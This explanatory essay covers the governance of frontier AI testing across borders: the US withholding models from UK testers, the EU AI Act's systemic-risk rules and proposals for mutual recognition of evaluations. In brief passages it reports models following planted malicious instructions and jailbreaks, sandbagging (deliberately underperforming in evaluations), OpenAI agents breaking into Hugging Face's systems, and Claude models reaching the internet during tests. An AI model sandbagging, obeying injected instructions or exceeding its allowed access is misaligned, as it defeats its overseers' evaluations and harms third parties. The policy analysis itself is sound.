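Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026. On 9 September Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a Financial Times report that UK AISI had not received the model for testing before release. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access, and Anthropic's announcement limited the model to US organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners in the US and abroad. It did not say in the announcement that officials had told it to exclude the British.

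That explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were an unnamed senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the following day. The White House did not reply to reporters' questions, and both companies declined to comment.

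Two days before the Politico story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

The senior official also told Politico that US review first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with what happened in June. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had worked with both the US government and UK AISI to test its safeguards. The official could still be right if American agencies had always reviewed models a little earlier, but no public account shows that they had.

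On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), repeated the story without confirmation from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper stories, but UK AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for longer.

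Later test results are better evidence that the institute regained access. On 1 December UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, they faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both. But GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale since mid-November, so the December report does not prove that the testers had it before release.

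Nothing in the public record suggests that Britain missed a danger during those weeks. But the dispute shows that the home government can suspend a market country's testing with an informal request, without any law, published order or finding about the model.

### If every home country rules

If the United States gets to decide because "they're American companies," other governments can claim the same right over their own developers. Chinese authorities would then decide whether models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have crossed a threshold, and Washington would have to accept their decision.

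The US government plainly does not intend to wait for a Chinese finding before acting against Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* lists measures that the Trump administration has considered. One would have let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another would have put a Chinese developer on the Entity List, cutting it off from American business unless the government granted a licence. Officials also discussed an advisory to discourage use of the models.

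A home authority may also test for different risks from those that concern other governments. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion, and much of the accompanying standards concerns political content. The rules do not apply to a developer that offers nothing to the public in China. Chinese regulators could therefore clear a model in good faith and still give the British or American government little information about its cyber-attack risk.

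For open-weight models, other countries do not need to rely on the home authority's assessment. Their institutes can run the models on their own computers and remove the safeguards by further training. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on most of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

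These numbers measure weak safeguards more than dangerous ability, and a model can be easy to misuse without being able to do much harm. They are still useful evidence, and CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek or Beijing to get them. In this respect, foreign testers can examine a Chinese open-weight model more freely than an American closed one. But they usually start testing after the weights are published, when nobody can recall the copies.

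CAISI has an interest in the results, too. Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that American AI dominates and as a warning against relying on foreign models. The measurements may still be right, and other institutes can repeat them. But a Chinese official could object to CAISI's tests for the same reason an American official would object to Chinese tests of GPT-6.

Defenders of home rule can limit the principle to governments that others trust. This is more plausible, but a ruling then counts because of the evaluator's competence and honesty, not the developer's nationality. A developer's home country can also be unclear. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company, so both Britain and the United States could claim it.

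The exemption for open-weight models also leaves a gap in the American framework. Officials told the industry in August that they were considering extending the framework to these models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. An extension would cover American developers who cooperate but not Chinese developers, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there was "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese models.

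### Secrecy

A foreign government that has to rely on the home country's ruling will want to know how the home country reached it, but in the American case it cannot find out. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details of the White House's AI framework, so allies could only guess at them. In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework, the list of participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A week later a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). By mid-October it was still secret, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders could not tell whether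 it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the June order into effect (as relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

The government has a good reason to keep its test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. But this does not justify hiding which companies take part, whether foreign governments may see the models or what legal basis the framework has. The executive order classifies only the benchmarking process. Secrecy may even weaken the home country's system, since Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer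 for a review they knew so little about.

In practice, other countries can't tell from a clearance why the model was cleared. When the administration let GPT-5.6 launch broadly in July, it could have concluded that the model was below the threshold, that it was above the threshold but had adequate safeguards, or simply that the administration had fixed the systems it cared about. A British or Japanese regulator would need to know which of these conclusions it had reached.

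### National champions and foreign users

A government may be lenient with a company that brings it wealth and military power. One aim of the June order is to protect "our global AI dominance", and a finding that forced a leading American developer to stop would work against that aim. The suspicion is fair, but it does not fit well with the events of 2026, when the administration took Anthropic's best models off the market days after launch and delayed OpenAI's, at a real cost to both companies.

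A home government can be tough on its developers without being impartial. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June controls may have been legitimate, but fears that a president could secretly clear one company's model and hold back a rival's. On the other side of politics, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised a similar worry, telling Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had. Bias for or against a company would make the home country's finding less reliable for everyone else.

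Even an unbiased home government would answer to its own citizens, and their interests can differ from those of people abroad. Suppose releasing a model would bring the world benefits *B* and expected damage *D*. The home country receives a share *b* of the benefits and suffers a share *s* of the damage. If it counts only its own gains and losses, it will allow the release as long as

*s* × *D* < *b* × *B*, or *D* < (*b* / *s*) × *B*.

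The world loses from the release once the damage, *D*, exceeds the benefits, *B*. A home country with 60% of the benefits and 30% of the damage would allow the model until the damage reached twice the benefits. A home country with 30% of the benefits and 60% of the damage would block it once the damage reached half the benefits, and people elsewhere would lose a net benefit. These figures are invented, but they show why foreigners might object to home rule whether it is lax or strict.

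The June directive was a case of the strict kind. It was designed to burden only foreigners. According to HSF Kramer, the legal technology company Legion sued because its Canadian teams had lost access.

Supporters can reply that home control often protects foreigners too. If the home country keeps a model off the market everywhere, the model cannot harm customers in any country. The US government also has a selfish reason to care about misuse abroad, because a cyber-attack by a foreign user may well hit an American network. The first point holds when the model is withheld from everyone, but a model available only to Americans can still be stolen, and an American can still use it against a target abroad.

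The protection has not reassured allied governments. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported within days that some doubted they could depend on American AI. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) argues that the cutoff treated allies as adversaries and gave them another reason to build their own systems. Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, counts 46 countries putting public money into some 135 such projects, and wants Washington to review leading models with its allies through the Network. The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe.

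## The view that each market should rule for itself: the EU AI Act

A government that distrusts the home country's ruling can make its own and enforce it in its own market. In the invented case, C's government would do this by banning the model. The European Union has taken this approach furthest. Under the AI Act, the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models in all 27 member states.

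Supporters argue that people exposed to a model are entitled to be protected by authorities that answer to them, wherever the developer is based. If someone uses a model to shut down a hospital in Lyon, French voters can punish the politicians who allowed the model to be sold, but not the American officials who cleared it. Governments already treat most imports this way. A Japanese carmaker has to meet American safety standards to sell a car in the United States, even if Japanese officials consider the car safe.

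Letting each market rule for itself also addresses the worry that a model's home country will give too little weight to damage abroad. A country that expects few of a model's benefits and much of its damage can refuse it without persuading Washington. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, makes an argument about AI that Europe does not build. It opens with two American decisions that affected Europeans: Anthropic's decision about who could use Mythos, and the US directive that took it offline.

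### How a model comes under the strictest duties

The Act applies to foreign developers under Article 2, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reproduces. It calls a company that places a model on the EU market a provider. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before entering the market, according to *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The AI Office can demand documents from that representative without sending staff to the developer's home country.

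According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can be classed as a systemic-risk model, which brings it under the strictest duties, in either of two ways. It may have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). Or the Commission may decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

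A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts. A common approximation for language models multiplies the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, by the number of tokens, the pieces of text it trains on, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the line.

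The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when the provider learns that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that companies allocate computing resources well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the condition. The Commission may therefore learn about a model while it is still in training, which seems to be earlier than the American review examines one. The notice does not give the Commission the power to stop the training run.

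A provider may argue with its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that its provider failed to report.

A panel of independent experts can also start the process by alerting the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel, as Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) records. The Commission may then investigate, but an alert does not oblige it to designate the model.

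### A model below the line

Suppose an American company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the same approximation, training took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 60% of the amount that triggers the presumption. The model is unusually good at cyber tasks for its size because the company trained it partly on a larger model's answers. About 12,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. The company does not believe the model has high-impact capabilities, so it sends no notice.

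A majority of the scientific panel suspects otherwise and alerts the AI Office. The office asks the company for documents. If those are not enough to check whether the company is complying with the Act, the office may evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, where the member states have representatives.

The Commission then applies the criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, which include the model's size, training data and compute, input and output types, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and number of users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and this model meets that criterion with 12,000 customers. But Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment, and a popular model with mediocre abilities would be a weak candidate for designation.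 Here the cyber results are a stronger reason to designate the model than its number of customers.

If the Commission designates the model, the company must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and its request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again. It can also ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, as companies can with other Commission decisions addressed to them.

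The model stays on sale throughout this dispute. Designation triggers the duties in Article 55, which are to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft. It is not a finding that the model is too dangerous. The American institute could test the same model's abilities and correctly conclude that it cannot break into a well-defended network, even though the Commission had decided that it needed closer supervision. A pause commitment that refers to dangerous ability should therefore not take effect merely because a model is designated, unless the developer has written it that way.

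The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, subject to trade-secret protections, so other governments should be able to see that a model has been designated even if the company objected.

### From an evaluation to a ban

Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, Article 92 also lets the AI Office evaluate it to investigate those risks. The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 makes this power much stronger than what an institute has under the voluntary agreements. The Commission can demand every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logs that would show what the testers are doing.

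The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, supported both powers when the regulation was still a draft. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) cites METR's early test of OpenAI's o3 model. METR had warned that its set-up was not robust to sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. An evaluator that only sends questions to a model and reads the answers may be unable to tell sandbagging from a real lack of ability. Uuk also argues that companies that know how the Commission tests models could adapt their models' behaviour to those tests.

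Uuk wanted the regulation to state that evaluators could have a version of the model without its safeguards as well as the version on sale. The final text does not specifically mention a version without safeguards, but it forbids technical or other constraints that would "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and the Commission could reasonably treat constant refusals as one of these. If it did, an EU evaluator in the invented case could demand the conditions under which C saw the model succeed. But the regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation, and a short test might still miss two successes in twenty attempts.

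The rules on outside experts are weaker than Uuk proposed. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must take into account their contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The final regulation requires a declaration of interest, which Uuk had found missing from the draft, but it still does not require a published summary of an evaluation's findings. If the Commission evaluated a model and took no action, other governments might learn as little about the reasons as they do from an American clearance.

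After an evaluation, Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" measures from the provider, and the AI Office may talk to the provider first. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. Unlike a developer's promise to the public, which has no counterparty, a commitment under this article is made to a body that can impose fines.

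The request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model also depends on the threat of a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €200 million in turnover could owe up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its sales, while a company with €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

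Because these steps take time, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act, as well as evidence of danger. For a very capable model, the breach would probably be a failure to assess or reduce systemic risk under Article 55. A careful developer whose model turned out to be dangerous anyway could contest an emergency ban by arguing that it had complied with the Act.

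Fines may also be too small to deter companies. A rich company in a close race could treat a €600 million fine as the price of keeping its model on sale for another quarter. Both the Act and the July regulation mention periodic penalty payments, which would normally grow for as long as a company disobeyed. Uuk complained that neither the Act nor the draft set out when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be, and the final regulation does not either.

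### What the Code of Practice leaves to the developer

The Act does not define a level of biological or cyber ability at which a developer must stop. It leaves most of that detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that companies can follow to show they meet their duties. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must demonstrate compliance in another way.

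Under the Code, a signatory has to define its own risk tiers for each systemic risk. It has to describe the tiers in terms of model capabilities, make them measurable, and explain why it considers the risk in a given tier acceptable. The signatory itself determines whether the risks are acceptable, and it promises to go ahead with development, release or use only if it has determined that they are. Because the promise covers development, it can in principle stop a training run, which the Commission's own powers do not clearly allow.

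Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) criticises this arrangement because a provider can present a value judgement as a technical method. When OpenAI tested the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 50 and refuses 30. It scores 50% if refusals count as successes and 20% if they count as failures. The same results would therefore cross a 40% threshold only if refusals count as successes.

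Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices and require them to explain each one. The office could then compare companies and challenge outliers. This would not give the EU a threshold of its own, and Lena thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong goal while the technology is changing quickly. For now, the European system mostly leaves the Commission to judge whether a developer's own thresholds and tests are good enough.

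The Code also asks signatories to use qualified independent evaluators alongside their own testers. It exempts models that are similarly safe to one already assessed, and companies that have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and skill in testing, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

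Those criteria do not mention nationality, so a provider could plausibly submit tests by UK AISI or CAISI as part of its evidence. (Article 39, on foreign assessment bodies, concerns a different part of the Act.) The Commission can run its own evaluation, so it would not have to accept UK AISI's or CAISI's conclusions. It might also want to check for influences the criteria leave out, such as CAISI's remit to oppose foreign regulation of American technology.

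### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, it had published *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a page for companies that build products on someone else's model and believe the model's provider has broken the rules. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to be ready.

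The best-known test of European access began before those powers took effect and did not depend on them. Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026 and gave it to selected, mostly American organisations so they could fix their software. UK AISI could also test it, as heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* notes, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could not. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May to ask that ENISA get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

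Anthropic offered ENISA access around the end of May, after meeting Commission officials in San Francisco. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the two sides then argued for months about the nature and scope of the access. The US export-control directive of 12 June interrupted the talks. After Washington lifted it, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had the model and was testing it. This was five months after the April announcement and about three months after selected partners received Mythos 5.

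By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of its release on 3 September. The difference between five months and one week suggests that the developer's choices matter a great deal, though OpenAI did not have to negotiate during an export ban. The Commission has not said whether political pressure or its new powers influenced Anthropic. ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model's safeguards were on.

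The episode is better evidence of what Europe can get by asking than of the Act's system at work, though The Next Web presents it as one of the first examples of that system. ENISA is a separate agency from the AI Office, and it tested the model by agreement. The Commission might have had trouble compelling access to Mythos 5, because the Act covers models on the EU market and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 only to American organisations. The Commission could have replied that Fable 5, the same model with more restrictions, was available to Europeans. Until that argument is settled, a country that keeps the strongest version of a model at home can also weaken a foreign regulator's claim to inspect it.

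The Commission's capacity is also limited. The AI Office began enforcement with 36 people, according to The Next Web. The Commission and ENISA are working with the EU's Joint Research Centre on a secure platform for testing advanced models, which they plan to have by the end of 2026. The platform would remove one cause of delay in the Mythos talks.

The office is also considering evaluations from inside companies. On 27 November it announced an online workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluations, the kind Anthropic and OpenAI committed to in the autumn. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what embedded evaluators should be able to see, including models a company uses only internally, and on what grounds the company could delay or redact publication. It also asks whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade the evaluators. Hungary has gone further and proposed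 placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, Martino Lena reports.

### Models that never leave the company

The question about internal models became urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI found in its technical report that an internal research model had played the broadest confirmed role. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes that this raises the question of whether the Act applies to a model that its developer uses but never releases, and argues that companies cannot assume such models are out of scope. Developers increasingly use AI to help build the next AI, so their most capable model at any time may be one that no customer has seen.

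The case for coverage relies on Recital 97. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. The recital exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but systemic-risk models do not qualify for this exemption. The drafters therefore seem to have considered internal use and decided that it should not exempt the most powerful models.

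The case against coverage relies on the Act's articles. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could describe almost any work by an unreleased model as research. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they cannot create a duty that the articles exclude. The Act's definition of putting a system into service for one's own use refers to use in the Union.

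The location of the work could therefore decide many cases. If a developer's employees in Dublin use an unreleased model every day to run a service for customers, the Commission has a good argument that the Act applies. If a team in San Francisco uses an unreleased model only to design experiments, the case for the research exclusion looks stronger, even though that model may be more dangerous. A court could reject either reading. Until a court rules, a developer has a reasonable legal argument that its strongest model is outside the Commission's reach if it uses the model only for such research.

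### Where the EU's power stops

Even a broad reading of the Act would not let the Commission halt training in California. Like a regulator in any market country, it can only put pressure on the developer through local sales. The developer could respond by delaying its European release and continuing to train in the meantime.

A market ban also does little against harm that crosses borders. Suppose a model's existence causes a country expected damage *D*, its legal sale there brings benefits *B*, and a national ban would prevent a share *q* of the damage. A ban then leaves the country better off only if

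*q* × *D* > *B*.

As an invented example, a model might do a country 10 units of damage and bring it 3 units of benefit. If the damage comes from bad medical advice to local patients, a ban might prevent 80% of it, or 8 units, which is well above the 3 units of benefit lost. If the damage comes from cyber-attacks that foreigners launch with a model they can still buy at home, a ban might prevent only 20% of it, or 2 units. The government would then do better to leave the model on sale, although the model does the country more than three times as much harm as good. Market rule is weakest for the cyber and biological risks that most pause commitments address.

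Several markets could put more pressure on a developer by acting together. A company that can do without European revenue may not be able to do without British, Japanese and Korean revenue as well. But each authority would first need evidence that the model was dangerous. If each insisted on running its own tests, the smaller authorities would need staff, secure computers and access to the model that even the Commission has struggled to obtain.

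## The view that one country's tests should count in the others

A smaller authority could avoid much of that cost by relying on tests that a trusted institute elsewhere has already run. Countries have long made such arrangements for manufactured goods. Switzerland and the EU have a mutual recognition agreement covering 20 product sectors. The agreement lets a product on the Swiss market go on sale in the EU without further administrative procedures, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

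### The case for sharing the work

Skilled evaluators are scarce. The technology trade body ITI (2024) told NIST that no "mature cadre" of AI red-teamers existed for external testing. More than two years later, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, that a mature system of independent evaluation still did not exist. Companies gain from facing fewer tests, but Christoph (2026), who wants European requirements to spread, also describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*.

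Repeated tests can also delay a release. If three institutes need four weeks each and work one after another, the model waits 12 weeks. If they worked at the same time, the wait would fall to four weeks, but every institute would need access on the same day, and the White House asked for the opposite in September 2026. So far the duplication is modest. Anthropic's *Policy* page names two government bodies that test its models before release, CAISI and UK AISI. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced agreements with the same two. The burden would grow if Japan, South Korea and others insisted on their own tests.

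The third argument is the risk of theft, which supporters of home rule also cite. If each site holding an unreleased model has an independent 3% chance of a leak in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is 3% with one site, about 11% with four and about 26% with ten. Outside access has already caused trouble. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had reached Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems, according to Fortune (2026). In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during security tests, and blamed a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. Reuters reported that the company then paused outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models for several weeks.

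Giving a few institutes access to a model adds little to the risk of theft if the developer has already shared it widely. One security executive told Fortune that thousands of people at about 40 companies had probably had access to Mythos Preview. The argument for limiting access is stronger for versions without safeguards, which a thief could misuse more easily. It also applies to the tests, because each institute that receives a secret set of questions could leak it.

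However, repeating a test can be worthwhile. A second laboratory that checks a kettle's wiring will usually get the same answer as the first, but a second institute that tests a model may bring out abilities that the first did not. If a model has a dangerous ability and each institute has a 60% chance of finding it, three independent tests will find it about 94% of the time, compared with 60% for a single recognised test. In the invented hacking case, if C had relied on A's or B's test, it would never have run the one that succeeded. Institutes could recover some of this loss by pooling their money for one longer test, though they might then all miss the same thing.

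### Four things a country can recognise

"Mutual recognition" can mean commitments of very different strength. The European Medicines Agency, for example, uses the term for agreements between regulators to recognise each other's "regulatory assessments, inspections or reviews". For AI, a country could recognise another's test data, the competence of its testing body, a certificate, or the decision on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

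Suppose Institute B tests whether a model would help novices make a biological weapon. Thirty volunteers with no laboratory training get access to the model and two weeks to grow a harmless virus that stands in for a dangerous one. Twelve succeed, or 40%, but the graders disagree about whether to count four of them because their cultures are badly contaminated. B's government has set its threshold at a 50% success rate, and C's government at 30%.

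If C's government recognises only the test data, it accepts B's records of what the volunteers did and does not repeat the experiment, but it can still grade the four doubtful cultures itself. If it counts them as successes, the success rate is 40% and the model has crossed C's threshold. If it does not, the rate is 8 in 30, or 27%, and the model has not crossed it.

Recognising B's competence is a broader promise, because C's government accepts in advance that B is qualified to run tests to C's specifications. If C's rules give volunteers a month, B runs a month-long test, and C treats the results as if its own institute had produced them. C can no longer insist on using its own laboratory, but it still designs the test, sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

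When B issues a certificate, it also applies C's threshold. B might count the contaminated cultures and certify that the model has crossed the 30% line, or leave them out and certify that it has not. C's government has to accept either answer without examining the cultures.

If C's government recognises B's decision itself, C's own threshold no longer matters. If B's government rules that a 40% success rate is below its 50% threshold, C's government must allow the model on sale, even though the same result would have crossed C's threshold.

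Recognising another country's test data or the competence of its evaluators can therefore spare a developer a second test while each government still makes its own decision. A government that recognises a foreign certificate or decision accepts the other country's conclusion, which also encourages developers to seek out the most lenient regulator. As a safeguard, Anthropic's framework suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the highly rated ones to developers, especially in high-stakes cases.

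Ordinary agreements also have a narrower purpose, which is to help a product that has passed its tests enter another market. An agreement on dangerous AI abilities would have to specify whether a failure counts abroad too. If country A clears a model and country C finds that it has crossed the threshold, full recognition would require each government to accept the other's finding. Governments could avoid this contradiction by recognising only findings of danger and continuing to check one another's clearances, but developers would then be spared few repeated tests.

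### What the proposals ask for

Companies have supported the general idea for years. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) called for "experimenting with Mutual Recognition agreements", without specifying what countries should recognise. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes that national institutions share methods and "recognize trusted evidence", which is closest to recognising test data. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write open specifications for assessing AI so that different organisations can reuse the same evidence.

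Researchers have made more specific proposals. *Looking ahead* (2025), from the University of Oxford, suggests that the AI Office and UK AISI align how they set and measure risk thresholds, to achieve "mutual risk measurement recognition". Christoph would start with a smaller step, in which institutes agree on the "minimum contents" of an evaluation report so that regulators can use one another's results "without full mutual recognition". A report would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they elicited its abilities, which statistical tests they applied and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then judge the test by its own standard. Christoph accepts that different methods can reveal different risks, and would standardise only the reports.

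Trade bodies mostly argue that accepting other countries' tests would lower the cost of compliance. ITI and Orgalim (2024), which represent technology companies, say that where the EU and the United States cannot harmonise standards, an agreement on conformity assessment can make the process "less burdensome for manufacturers". They were writing about technology products in general, which have much more settled requirements than frontier models do.

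In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California's governor on OpenAI's behalf to treat developers as complying with the state's requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane argued that a state cannot match national testing that draws on sensitive information. That is a good reason for California to use federal results, but under this proposal a signature would have been enough, regardless of later test results for a particular model.

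### Trade law and Article 39

The broadest legal basis for recognition is Article 6 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Members must accept the results of one another's conformity assessments "whenever possible", even if their procedures differ, as long as they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. They may first consult on whether the foreign bodies are competent, and may limit acceptance to results from bodies the exporting country has designated. The article also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements.

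A developer would struggle to use this rule for a frontier model. The agreement covers products, but most customers use these models over the internet, which looks more like buying a service. Article 6 also presupposes that someone has checked the product against a written requirement, and a finding that a model can help novices grow a virus is not by itself such a check. A government may also withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, so the US government could withhold the results another country would need to judge whether the American test was equivalent.

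According to the European Commission's *Article 39* page, the EU AI Act allows a foreign body to do the work of a notified body, an organisation authorised to check products against EU requirements. The EU must first have concluded an agreement with the body's country, and the body must meet the Act's standards for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The Commission's *Recital 127* page links this provision to the EU's World Trade Organization commitments and says the Commission should "pursue the conclusion of mutual recognition agreements with third countries".

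Both provisions concern conformity assessment, which applies only to the requirements for high-risk AI systems, according to the definition quoted in an annotated copy of *Article 39*. These systems could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act regulates systemic-risk models in a separate chapter, under which the developer evaluates its own model and the AI Office supervises. No notified body certifies these models, so there is no certificate for a foreign institute to issue instead. An American laboratory could check a high-risk system for the European market under an agreement based on Article 39, but the Commission would not have to accept CAISI's finding on a frontier model's biological abilities.

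The Commission could still seek a separate agreement on frontier models, since the recital encourages it to explore "possible international instruments". Until there is one, a foreign institute's results can serve only as evidence under the Code of Practice.

### The search for an agreement

As of early December 2026, no governments have announced an agreement to recognise one another's evaluations of frontier models, or negotiations towards one. The nearest commitment is in cybersecurity, where the EU and the United States promised in a joint trade statement in August 2025 to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement. Nine months later, in *Adoption of EU-US Trade Deal and Launch of EU-US Digital Dialogue* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE was still stressing the "urgent need to start working" on it.

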